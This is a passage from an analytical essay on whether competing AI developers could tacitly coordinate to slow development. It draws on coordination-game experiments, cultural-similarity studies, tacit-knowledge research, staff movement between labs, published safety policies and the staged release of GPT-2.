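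The human results came from experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham with around 50 participants, who answered 14 multiple-choice questions in each city. Some instructions asked people merely to pick an answer, some to guess what a partner would pick, and some to coordinate with the partner. The researchers put the same questions to each model 90 times, shuffling the order of the options. They measured success by the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If *n* players answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, this chance is

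Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

They then multiplied by the number of options, so that questions with many options would be comparable with questions that had few.

When asked just to pick, the models in the main analysis agreed with each other more than people did, because people's personal favourites vary. The gap narrowed when they were asked to guess or coordinate. The models still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but they did clearly worse on the Nottingham questions, and worst where the obvious answer depended on local culture. There they leaned towards options that were central in some structural sense, while people used a wider range of cues.

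More reasoning did not help. When Aharon and colleagues let OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B think for longer, it often produced elaborate arguments and then chose the first option in the list, which is a poor way to match others because the order was random. Telling the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans worked much better, and brought them up to or beyond the human level in both sets of questions. Models from the same family also agreed with one another more than models from different families.

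The researchers also tested a game with conflicting interests. Two players divide discs on a board, each wanting as many as possible, and both are penalized for any disc they disagree about. GPT-oss-120B and a smaller version of the same model each played against recorded choices of university students. Without special instructions, both models earned 28.5 points on average, but the students earned 32.0 against the larger model and 18.8 against the smaller one. The larger model was better at avoiding disputes, but its opponent got almost all the benefit, which a company might not want from an adviser.

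These experiments are not evidence that language models already coordinate companies. The models answered quiz questions and divided discs, and most of the detailed results concern open-weight models older than the ones companies now use. A model advising a company would also have access to confidential plans that differ between companies, so its advice should differ too. Even if the advice matched, it would not necessarily favour restraint.

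### From paid volunteers to chief executives

The people in these experiments were mostly students and online workers, playing against strangers for a few dollars. The Danish students in the canteen game did not play for real money. An executive deciding whether to delay a model may have billions of dollars at stake, months to think, and a staff to do the analysis. She has probably met her rivals, knows how they behaved last time, and can speak in public whenever she likes. These differences could make coordination easier than it was in the laboratory. But she has to predict what an organisation will do, and its board or investors may overrule the person she knows. A rival also has far stronger reasons to mislead her than the participants had to mislead each other.

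The percentages therefore should not be applied to AI companies. That 85% of online players made hot dogs or buns is no reason to think 85% of AI companies would pace after a public announcement. The comparisons within each experiment are more useful, because they change one thing and hold the players constant. Players coordinated more often with public news than with private news, in pairs than in large groups, and with equal payoffs than with unequal ones. It is hard to see why larger stakes would reverse any of these results, though they could well change the size of the effects.

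Expertise does not obviously solve the problem either. The canteen game players most like AI researchers were the 80 Danish students, who were taking a course on artificial intelligence and multi-agent systems. They lost an average of 83 cents a round, compared with $1.59 for the online players, but the safe plan would have cost them 2 cents. They showed the most awareness of the danger at 8:50, and also the most confidence that their partners would use the same cutoff as they did.

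## Studies of how cultural similarity affects prediction and coordination

Most players in these experiments knew almost nothing about their partners, whereas AI companies know much more about each other, including which rivals are based in the same country or hire similar people. Similarity could help two companies coordinate by changing what they want, how well they predict each other or how much they trust each other.

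### Preference, prediction and trust

In the pacing game, the companies' goals determine the payoffs. A predicts B well if *p*, A's estimate of the chance that B will pace, is accurate, and A trusts B if *p* is high, whether or not it is accurate. *Lost in Translation?*, by Ahern, Daminelli and Fracassi, names three corresponding obstacles that companies with different cultural values face when they merge: mismatched goals, misunderstanding and mistrust.

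Trust and accurate prediction can have very different results. Suppose half of A's possible rivals always pace and half always race. If A cannot tell which kind it faces, it races every time and averages 6. If it can tell, it paces with the pacers, races with the racers, and averages 7. If it trusts everyone, it always paces and averages 5, which is less than it gets with neither trust nor information.

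When racing alone is worth 12 to A, similarity can help only by changing what A wants, unless A treats its own choice as evidence about B's. For example, A's staff might care enough about their colleagues at B to value a lead over them at less than 10.

### Predicting people from another country

Jackson and Xing (2014) tested prediction and coordination together in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*. They recruited more than 1,000 people online, most of them in India or the United States. Two players each chose one of three payment splits: 30 cents each, 20 cents for the first player and 50 for the second, or the reverse. If their choices matched, they received those amounts, and otherwise they got nothing. The unequal splits paid 70 cents in total instead of 60, but one player had to accept 30 cents less than the other.

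Most players chose the equal split, but players in India chose an unequal one more often than Americans did, sometimes even when it left them with the smaller share. Jackson explained that a player who expects her partner to try for 50 would rather accept 20 than get nothing. If her partner will choose either the equal split or the one that favours him, accepting 20 gives her more on average when he is more than 60% likely to favour himself.

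Players predicted the choices of people from their own country more accurately than those of people from the other country. They also matched their compatriots more often and earned more as a result. *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, describes the players' mistakes. Indian players could usually tell when other Indians would choose an unequal split, but wrongly expected the same of Americans. Americans expected Indians to play as Americans did. Both groups therefore made a national version of the false consensus error, expecting people from the other country to play like their compatriots.

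Not knowing about the difference hurt the players more than the difference itself. An Indian player who knew that her American partner would choose the equal split could have chosen it too, and earned 30 cents instead of nothing. But if he also knew about Indian players and adjusted to her, their choices would again fail to match. Players therefore need to know which of them will adapt, as well as what people from the other culture tend to choose.

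This is direct evidence that people can coordinate better with others like themselves because they predict those people's choices better. The stakes were tiny, though, and the two populations differed in more than culture. Twenty cents buys more in India, for example, which might have made players there more willing to accept it.

Cultural similarity did not improve prediction in a prisoner's dilemma between Chinese and American students. *An experimental study of intra- and international cooperation* reports on 627 students at Wuhan University in China and Chapman University in the United States, who played in December 2020 or March 2022. Each student played once and knew only which country the other player lived in. If both players cooperated, each earned 8 tokens, and if both defected, each earned 4. If only one defected, the defector earned 12 and the cooperator earned 2. Afterwards,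 the students guessed what percentage of players from their partner's country had cooperated, and earned a small reward if they came within ten percentage points.

| Who guessed about whom | Average guess | Actual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese about Chinese | 56.9% | 47.2% |
| Chinese about Americans | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| Americans about Americans | 54.8% | 57.1% |
| Americans about Chinese | 57.3% | 46.9% |

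Chinese students were more accurate about Americans than about one another, but they may not have had special insight into Americans. All four average guesses were between 53% and 58%, so students in both countries seem to have expected about the same of Americans and Chinese. Those guesses were roughly right for Americans and about ten points too high for Chinese, though the ten-point errors fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

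Local knowledge may help more with predicting whether people will follow a convention, such as splitting money equally, than with predicting how many strangers will give up money to cooperate. National reputations can also become outdated. In an experiment Hemesath and Pomponio published in 1998, Chinese students cooperated more than American students. The later study found the opposite, although it also recruited its students differently.

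People who share a country can still misunderstand each other. Nautilus' *We're Bad at Understanding Our Political Opponents* (2024) describes a survey of 256 people born and living in the United States. They were poor at predicting their political opponents' beliefs, even when they thought they knew them.

### A shorthand that outsiders cannot use

Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, created small cultures in the laboratory and studied what happened when they merged. They put students into pairs, which they called firms, and gave everyone the same 16 pictures of people in offices. In each round, one student played the manager and was told to describe eight of the pictures in a given order, and the other, the employee, had to pick them out in that order. Each earned $1 minus a third of a cent for every second they took.

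The pairs played 20 rounds, swapping roles each time. One pair first described a picture as two men and a woman looking at computers with what seemed to be PowerPoint charts, and also mentioned their ties, her hair and where one man was pointing. After several rounds, they just said "PowerPoint." Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching." The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth.

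Then the researchers merged two pairs. For ten more rounds, the manager from one pair described the pictures to two employees at once: her old partner and a student from the other pair. The fourth student dropped out. In the first round after the merger, the average time rose to 130 seconds. The new employee took 146 seconds and the old partner 114, so the merger also slowed the person who already knew the manager's shorthand.

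By the fourth round, both employees were taking about 80 seconds. In the last five rounds they averaged 61 seconds, still slower than the 52 seconds the separate pairs had averaged just before merging. Performance fell in all 11 mergers. The extra person was probably not the reason, because five groups that had three members from the start did as well as the pairs. Some of what the students had learned carried over, since even newly merged groups were much faster than beginners.

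The students underestimated how long the merged firm would take. They made their estimates before the merger, after seeing both pairs' times for every round. The average guess was 69 seconds, and the true average was 86. Of the 43 students, 33 guessed too low.

Managers and employees in the merged firms also blamed each other. One manager kept telling a new employee to look for the coffee mugs, while the employee, whose old firm had called the picture "cupboard in back," kept asking whether there was a cupboard. The manager became annoyed and would not check. On a nine-point scale of ability, employees who had changed firms gave their old manager 6.7 and their new one 4.8. Members of the acquiring firm recognised that the newcomer had a harder job but still rated the newcomer less able than their old colleague, although the difference was statistically clear only in the employees' ratings.

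This is the clearest laboratory case of shared tacit knowledge that helps people coordinate within their group but not with outsiders. The students could have explained what "PowerPoint" meant if asked, so their knowledge was more like the married couple's love of cappuccino than a doctor's feel for a disease. Although the students had a good deal in common, all being from the California Institute of Technology or Carnegie Mellon University, their shorthands were incompatible after only 20 rounds.

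The experiment measured how well people understood messages, which is different from predicting whether a rival will pace. The students also wanted the same outcome and could talk freely, so they discovered a misunderstanding within about a minute. Two companies that both use the word "dangerous" but apply it to different test results might not discover the difference until one had released a model that the other thought they had both ruled out.

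### Why people trust those like themselves

Researchers had long found that ethnically diverse places provide fewer public goods, such as drainage or security, which benefit people whether or not they contributed. In *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2007) tried to separate possible explanations. Members of a group may cooperate because they care about each other, for example, or because each expects the others to punish cheating. The team ran a series of games with 300 randomly chosen people in the slums of Kampala, Uganda.

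They sorted the possible explanations into three families. "Preference" explanations concern what people want and how much they care about each other. "Technology" explanations concern what a group can do together, such as work more productively. "Strategy selection" explanations concern why people with the same wants and abilities might still behave differently, for example because they follow different norms.

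In a 2006 version of the paper, Habyarimana and colleagues reported no evidence that members of the same ethnic group had similar tastes, were more generous to one another or worked together more productively. According to the Center for Global Development's *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, the results suggest that ethnically similar communities succeed because their norms and institutions make it easier to punish people who do not cooperate.

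The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Ethnic Identity, Collective Action and Conflict* adds that the effect was strongest among people who were otherwise least likely to cooperate. One would expect this if people were responding to the threat of punishment, since generous people would have cooperated anyway. Apparent favouritism may therefore be a norm of returning favours that lets people take risks without fearing that others will cheat them.

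In the pacing game, similarity in Kampala seems to have raised *p*, and people had good reason for their trust. If the same holds among AI companies, a common professional background would help most where the profession can penalize a company for breaking an unspoken limit. For instance, researchers might refuse to work for it. A similar outlook without such a penalty might help much less.

However, attitudes to another country can affect cooperation apart from what people expect others to do. In the experiment with Chinese and American students, those who thought better of the other country were more likely to cooperate with its students, while those who thought better of their own were less likely to. These patterns held when the analysis controlled for how much cooperation each student expected, so they probably reflect goodwill more than prediction.

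Such goodwill can fade quickly. Between December 2020 and March 2022, the average rating that Chinese students in the cross-national games gave the United States fell from 3.2 to 2.8 out of 5. Expectations also mattered. When a Chinese student expected one percentage point more cooperation, her chance of cooperating rose by about 1.2 points, compared with 0.6 for an American.

Cultural similarity is also linked to trust outside the laboratory. In *Cultural biases in economic exchange?*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2009) studied how much people in European countries trusted one another. Trust depended partly on the country being trusted, and partly on how similar the two countries were in religion, genetic background and physical appearance, and how often they had fought. Countries with less trust in each other traded and invested less with each other, even after the researchers controlled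 for each country's own characteristics. The effect was stronger for goods that require more trust from the buyer.

Trust might increase trade, but trade might also increase trust. To address this, Guiso and colleagues used only the part of trust that cultural factors could explain in a 2004 version, and the estimated effect of trust on trade doubled or tripled. This method works only if those factors affect trade through trust alone. People from similar countries may also understand each other's customs and contracts better, in which case the estimate combines the effect of trust with the effect of better prediction. Still, the result suggests that similarity would matter most for an agreement that companies could not verify, because it would require the most trust.

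Dorrough and Glöckner (2016), in *Multinational investigation of cross-societal cooperation*, tested representative samples from Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States, and found that people across these countries shared stereotypes about how cooperative each nation was. Such a stereotype could be self-fulfilling in a coordination game. If everyone expects AI companies from one country to race, their rivals will race against them, and those companies will then have good reason to race too.

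### Mixed results in the stag hunt

Cultural similarity does not always make people more willing to risk cooperating. *Coordination Within and Across Two Cultures* (Camera, Gilmore and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a stag hunt with students at an American and a Chinese university. American students, especially women, chose the risky, cooperative option more often when their partner was Chinese than when their partner was American. Chinese men chose it less often with American partners than with Chinese ones.

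In *Ambiguity when playing coordination games across cultures*, British and East Asian students at the University of Exeter played a stag hunt and a bargaining game. The researchers expected players to make safer choices against someone from another culture, because they would be less sure what that person would do. The East Asian students' choices did not differ significantly depending on the other player's culture.

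Other experiments compare cultures without mixing them. Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson (2011) repeated in Iceland a complex game in which American students had coordinated very well without talking, and the Icelanders behaved much the same. *Collectivism-individualism* compares players from different cultural backgrounds. One group coordinated better, but the researchers warn that this may partly reflect how they built the games. Even a clear difference between cultures would not show that players coordinate better with their own group than with outsiders.

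A shared culture can also make coordination harder. *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor* describes a stag hunt with 122 high- and low-caste men in ten villages in Uttar Pradesh, India. Earlier experiments, all with American university students, had found that pairs who play repeatedly almost always settle on cooperation. The Indian results suggest that cultures differ in whether a man who loses money because of his partner's choice takes it as an insult. Two men who both see such a loss as an insult may understand each other perfectly and still may find it hard to resume cooperating after one failure to coordinate, because each would rather retaliate than take another risk.

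Bounded generalized reciprocity theory, a psychological theory, gives one reason to expect similarity to help. It holds that people treat dealings with members of their own group as if everyone's interests were aligned, and expect their partners to do the same. A group member would therefore see something like the pacing game even when the monetary payoffs made it a prisoner's dilemma. Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (2026), examined the theory using minimal groups, which experimenters create from trivial distinctions. Members of these groups have no shared history or private shorthand, so any favouritism between them would have to come from expectations or goodwill rather than better knowledge of each other.

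The mixed results make it hard to give a general rule, but they are easier to reconcile if prediction and trust are treated separately. Jackson and Xing's players did better with their compatriots because they knew the local convention. In an ordinary stag hunt, everyone can already see which outcome is best, so knowing the local convention may add little. Players need to trust their partner to take the risk, and they can sometimes trust a foreigner more.

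### From national cultures to companies

None of these studies tested AI developers. The role-playing game Intelligence Rising included four groups from AI companies, but its organisers did not compare similar teams with dissimilar ones. Researchers could easily design a direct test by describing a worrying test result to staff at several companies, asking what their own company and each rival would do, and comparing the answers. However, staff might not know what their executives would decide.

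Professional culture may matter more to AI developers than nationality, although none of these experiments sets one against the other. The merger experiment gives some support to this idea, because what separated its students was the work they had done together and not where they came from. It also gives a reason for caution about professional culture, since people in one profession who work at different companies may develop different shorthands. (How much American and Chinese developers actually have in common is a separate matter.)

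Companies that share a background may also make the same mistakes. Three-quarters of the students in the merger experiment were too optimistic about the merged firm, even though they could see every earlier result. If they had consulted each other, most would have found that others shared their optimism. Two AI companies whose researchers had the same training could likewise both underestimate a danger, and each might take the other's agreement as evidence that it was right.

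Similarity does not always help, even when both sides judge the situation correctly, because players sometimes do best by making different choices, as when two companies consider entering a market that has room for only one. In *The Differential Impact of Friendship on Cooperative and Competitive Coordination*, Chierchia, Tufano and Coricelli (2020) note that nobody had tested the common assumption that friendship helps tacit coordination across both games that reward matching choices and games that reward different ones. If two similar safety teams choose the same research project for the same reasons, predicting each other's choice helps only if one of them then picks a different project.

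A company that is easy to predict may also be easy to exploit. In Jackson and Xing's game, a player who is known to settle for 20 cents invites her partner to go for 50. The same can happen in an AI race if two companies that both race are likely to cause a disaster. Suppose racing alone pays 12 and both racing costs each company 2, while the other payoffs are those of the pacing game. If A gives B a probability *p* of pacing, racing is better for A when

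12*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 10*p*

which simplifies to *p* > 1/2. Here A races because it is confident that B will pace, which is the reverse of the pacing game. If A knows B's cautious culture well enough to be certain, it takes 12 and leaves B with nothing. If A thought B slightly more likely to race than to pace, it would pace, and B could get 10 by pacing as well.

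## What AI developers share and what they can see of one another

A company can learn about a rival's culture by hiring people who used to work there. These recruits also bring technical know-how, some of it unwritten. Sociologists have studied how such knowledge moves between competing laboratories.

### Know-how that does not travel on paper

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful new type of gas laser. *The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Collins (1974), traced how the technique reached Britain. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories and at the North American ones that had helped pass it on. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and journals had published articles about it, but Collins found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people who had one, or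 had gained a member of staff from them. Of the 12 links that carried useful knowledge, four involved somebody moving for a long period.

Collins later gave Physics Today an example of what the articles left out. The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. Anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. People who had visited another laboratory knew to build a frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

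Often the experts did not know what mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory could not make electrodes that precise. A third filed its electrodes roughly into shape using templates, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Competition made it harder still for laboratories to learn from one another. Hardly any laboratory turned visitors away, but some showed them only part of the apparatus or answered questions without volunteering anything, so visitors who didn't know what to ask learned little. One scientist claimed to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." The exception was a British defence laboratory that helped the others freely. It was so far ahead that it had little to fear from them, and no leading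 AI developer is in that position.

Mackenzie and Spinardi make a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet designers tried to copy it with Stalin's full support, but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. This was partly because they lacked skills and partly because they had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original, so having a few experienced people was not enough either.

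These studies are about knowing how to build something, which is different from knowing what a rival will decide. But someone who has worked at a rival has probably also seen how it makes decisions, including whose doubts can delay a project and which warnings managers tend to ignore.

### The same few people

Many leading figures in AI have worked for several of the main developers. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) maps the connections between about 60 of them and some 40 organisations. Researchers from Google Brain, a former Google AI research group, helped build OpenAI. People from OpenAI then founded Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, and helped found xAI, now SpaceXAI.

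Some researchers have moved back and forth between developers. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the Google paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, left Google in 2021 to start a company and returned in 2024. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he moved to OpenAI in June 2026. Three of the former OpenAI researchers who founded Thinking Machines Lab went back to OpenAI together in January 2026. Another co-founder had already returned to Meta, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*

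Researchers take their ways of thinking with them when they move between companies. At OpenAI, Jared Kaplan developed scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its developer uses more data and computing power. He then co-founded Anthropic, which used the same laws in its planning. Researchers at both companies could therefore form similar expectations of what a larger training run would achieve.

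These companies share a history but still disagree about safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its approach, although they had presumably seen much the same evidence as the colleagues who stayed. Fletcher and Khan find that OpenAI's safety researchers have since tended to leave for Anthropic or new ventures, while more commercially minded people have stayed or come back. Staff movement can therefore make two companies less alike while helping each understand the other.

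The network may look denser than the industry is, because Fletcher and Khan chose people in leading roles, who are especially likely to have worked at several well-known companies.

### Counting the moves

The data firm Zeki has made a broader and more recent count, tracking 20,900 researchers and engineers at 10 companies using public information compiled in August 2026. Nolan reports that 60% of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to three rivals (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI).

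The movement of staff between developers can be very one-sided. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic, according to data from the investment firm SignalFire reported in Fortune (2025). A company that gains most of the people who move probably learns more about its rivals than they learn about it.

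Staff moves between developers help coordination less when they go mostly one way. If A hires many of B's staff and B hires few of A's, A may know that B would rather pace but doubt that B knows A would too. In the pacing game, that doubt can be enough to make A race.

What recruits know about their former employers also goes out of date. Zeki found that the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% a year at OpenAI. At those rates, at least 60% of Anthropic's current researchers and engineers, and at least 49% of OpenAI's, arrived within the past year, so someone who left either company a year ago would not have worked with them there.

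Zeki's count leaves out managers and executives, who decide whether to pause or release a model. Other researchers use much looser measures. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) identifies about 1.2 million AI workers in American job records and links two companies if one has hired even a single AI worker from the other within five years. An engineer who moved four years ago would be enough to link two companies, but she is unlikely to know much about her old employer's current plans.

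Conferences probably reveal less than former colleagues do, and so do benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The British laser builders learned from conference gossip who had succeeded, but not how. Benchmark scores show roughly how good a rival's released model is, though Fletcher and Khan warn that a high score may reflect heavy optimisation for familiar tasks. Unlike what a new recruit says in private, conferences and benchmarks have the advantage of being public, so every developer can see the same score and knows that the others have seen it.

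### Twelve safety policies

Developers also publish policies that describe how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as they stood in December 2025.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
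| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that aims to reveal a model's full capabilities | 7 |

(Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run a copy.)

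The policies have a lot in common, but a third of them set no conditions for halting development, the commitment most relevant to pacing. They also differ in which dangers they cover. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all list AI that automates AI research, the danger most closely tied to the race, but Meta and xAI do not.

Even policies that cover the same danger define it differently. A model meets Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and similar weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use them. OpenAI's "High" threshold is similar for known biological and chemical threats, but compares the model's help with that of tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considers how much additional harm people with low to medium resources could be expected to cause. The same test result could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's,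 much as the students in the merger experiment used different names for the same picture.

### Shared judgement, copying and law

AI companies' safety policies have common origins, so their similarity does not prove that the companies think alike. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own, and four more have since joined them. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice agree to define levels of risk in terms of what their models can do.

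A company might have capability thresholds because its researchers believe in them, because other companies had already written some, or because the law requires them. Common circumstances can also make companies alike. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) finds that as AI companies grow, their mix of jobs is becoming more like that of large technology companies. This can happen without anybody sharing a view about safety.

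The reason affects how much A can learn from B's policy. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be a company that would pace or one that would race. A pacing company would certainly publish a commitment to halt dangerous development, and a racing company would do so half the time to look responsible. If B publishes one voluntarily, the probability that B would pace rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3

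which is just enough for A to pace in the pacing game. If the law made every company publish the same commitment, B's would tell A nothing about B's own inclinations, and the probability would stay at one half.

But a law that companies expect regulators to enforce can make B predictable even if B dislikes it. Copying a policy can also help if B's staff and customers come to expect B to keep its word. These differ from shared judgement when something happens that the policy doesn't cover. Two companies whose researchers think alike may still respond in the same way, but two that only copied the same document have no particular reason to.

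A commitment that a company made before any law required it, or that goes further than the law, is better evidence of the company's judgement than one that only meets a legal requirement. The company may still change it, since all 12 policies include plans for revision.

### What rivals cannot see

A policy describes what a company will do if a model reaches some threshold, but not how close the company's unreleased models are to it. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. A rival would probably not know whether a model had reached that level, or whether OpenAI had then applied the safeguards.

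Other dangerous technologies have been easier to watch. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, American intelligence could monitor South Africa's small, secret nuclear weapons programme in reasonable detail. Anthropic has pointed out that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. A decision not to start a training run leaves even less to observe. A rival that releases nothing for several months might be pacing its development, testing a much better model, or recovering from a failed run.

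Developers have also become more secretive about their methods. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and would hold back some sensitive work on generative AI for six months. The new rules made it harder to publish research that gave away valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in Google's products. Rivals may therefore miss evidence of danger as well as evidence of progress. (A delay before rivals see a new model can also make it profitable to cheat on an understanding to pace.)

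Outsiders may still be unsure what to believe when a company publishes its safety findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered AI's role in AI research and development. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions, among other problems. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial early acceleration of AI research.

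A rival reading Anthropic's report would have learned what Anthropic concluded, but not whether Anthropic was right. This could be so even if Anthropic hid nothing, because a developer may not fully understand what it has built, just as the laser builders could not say why their own lasers worked.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce and share better evidence on three questions: what a company's internal incidents show about its models, and whether training could be hiding worse behaviour; whether AI agents inside the company could cause serious harm without anyone catching them; and how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress. The answer to the last question would be especially useful to rivals trying to judge the state of the race, so companies have a strong reason to keep it to themselves.

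### American and Chinese developers

Most of this evidence about shared careers comes from the United States and Europe. Fletcher and Khan's account includes the French company Mistral but traces no careers through a Chinese developer. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) maps moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, but it counts only moves within each market, so it cannot show how many people have worked on both sides of the Pacific. American and Chinese researchers may well have studied at the same universities or read the same papers, but they would learn little from this about how each other's companies make decisions today.

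Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, have published the weights of many of their models. American companies can download these and run any test they like, while Chinese companies can at most use Anthropic's or OpenAI's leading models as customers do. A copy of a model works straight away, unlike a copy of a laser, but other companies cannot learn from it which experiments failed, what the developer will build next or how the developer decided that the model was safe to release.

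METR's evaluation reports show that outsiders learn about the two groups in different ways. Of the 15 reports METR lists, 12 cover OpenAI or Anthropic models that it tested in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, and METR wrote them without the companies' involvement, most recently in June 2025. A partnership can give an evaluator information that it cannot get by downloading a model, such as how the company tested it.

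The two sides' written commitments also differ. None of the 12 companies in METR's comparison is from mainland China. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, agreed to the Seoul commitments, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes them in an undated list of companies that have yet to publish a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not in the comparison or on that list. However, Mistral and the American company Inflection AI are also on the list, so Chinese companies are not the only ones without a published framework. A company can also test its models carefully without publishing its testing rules.

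Developers could therefore misjudge one another in both directions. An American developer might assume that a Chinese rival with no published framework has no interest in safety, while a Chinese developer might assume that an American rival's framework commits it to slowing down, when the framework may set no conditions for halting development. Either might also expect the other to respond to a warning as it would itself. The Indian and American players made this kind of assumption when they divided money. These errors are plausible, but the evidence here does not show how common they are.

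Direct contact might correct some of them. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied physicists' efforts over several years to repeat measurements that Russian scientists had made on sapphire two decades earlier. He emphasised the importance of personal contact between the scientists and examined why they trusted one another. Such contact does not require changing jobs, since eight of the 12 links in his laser study did not involve anybody moving for long. Meetings between American and Chinese safety researchers could therefore convey things that documents leave out. But if the researchers saw each other as competitors, they might answer only the questions they were asked, as the laser builders did.

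### Which decisions insiders could predict

None of this evidence compares insiders' forecasts with what their rivals later did, so any estimate of how well they can predict each other is an inference. The judgements below apply to experienced staff at an American developer thinking about an American rival.

| Rival's decision | Can insiders predict it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which broad research methods to pursue | Often | Many staff learned the same methods, and some have worked at both companies |
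| Whether to test a major model for help with weapons or cyberattacks before release | Usually | Published policies and, increasingly, law |
| Whether a particular test result is bad enough to delay release | Sometimes | Similar concerns, but different thresholds |
| When to start or interrupt a large training run | Rarely | Rivals can't see the run or the results that prompted the decision |
| Whether to keep pacing if others do | Rarely | Little past behaviour to go on, and the answer depends on what a few executives expect of everyone else |

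Predictions about Chinese rivals are probably less reliable in most rows, particularly the second and third, because they publish fewer policies and there are perhaps fewer former colleagues to ask. Published weights can help with the first row, since they let outsiders study a finished model's design.

Insiders are therefore best at predicting routine technical choices, which many people make in similar ways. The pacing game depends on the last row, where a handful of people make the decision and replacing them can change it. In August 2026, Nolan reports, Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Former colleagues who had learned over many years how Hassabis weighed caution against speed now had to predict Kavukcuoglu's decisions instead.

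## Release decisions that depended on what rivals would do

In February 2019 OpenAI kept its newest model from the public and hoped that other developers would hold back similar ones, though it had no agreement with any of them. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research and traces who waited, who did not, and why.

### GPT-2, released in stages

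The language model GPT-2 could continue a passage of text more fluently than earlier models. Before the release, OpenAI's staff used it to write false news stories, including one about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and the quality of the stories worried some of them. On 14 February OpenAI published a small version with 117 million parameters (weights). It withheld three larger versions, the biggest with 1.5 billion. In May it said it would release them gradually, so that people could study the effects of each before the next came out.

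OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model only partly out of fear of the model itself. Employees told Shevlane that the decision was also symbolic, because they expected far more powerful models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to holding things back. OpenAI also wanted to set the terms of the discussion before Google did. In January, Google researchers had written that a related design might generate realistic long articles, and a senior OpenAI employee expected Google to publish in the normal way.

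Researchers normally published the paper, the code and often the model, so that others could check and build on the work. OpenAI's delay in releasing its model could be effective only while nobody else published an equivalent one, and many people were able to. The training text came from the public internet, and the computing cost between $25,000 and $50,000. People with the necessary skills were also spread across many organisations. One AI conference in 2020 accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations.

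| 2019 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news. Published the code and smaller versions, and gave the largest to researchers who asked |
| May | Hugging Face, an AI company | Promised to release nothing bigger until OpenAI did |
| June | Facebook and Harvard researchers | Trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters and kept it private |
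| June | Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany | Announced a copy of GPT-2, then decided not to publish it |
| August | Nvidia | Trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published only the code |
| August | Two graduate students at Brown University | Published a copy of the full GPT-2 |
| September | Salesforce | Published a model with 1.6 billion parameters |
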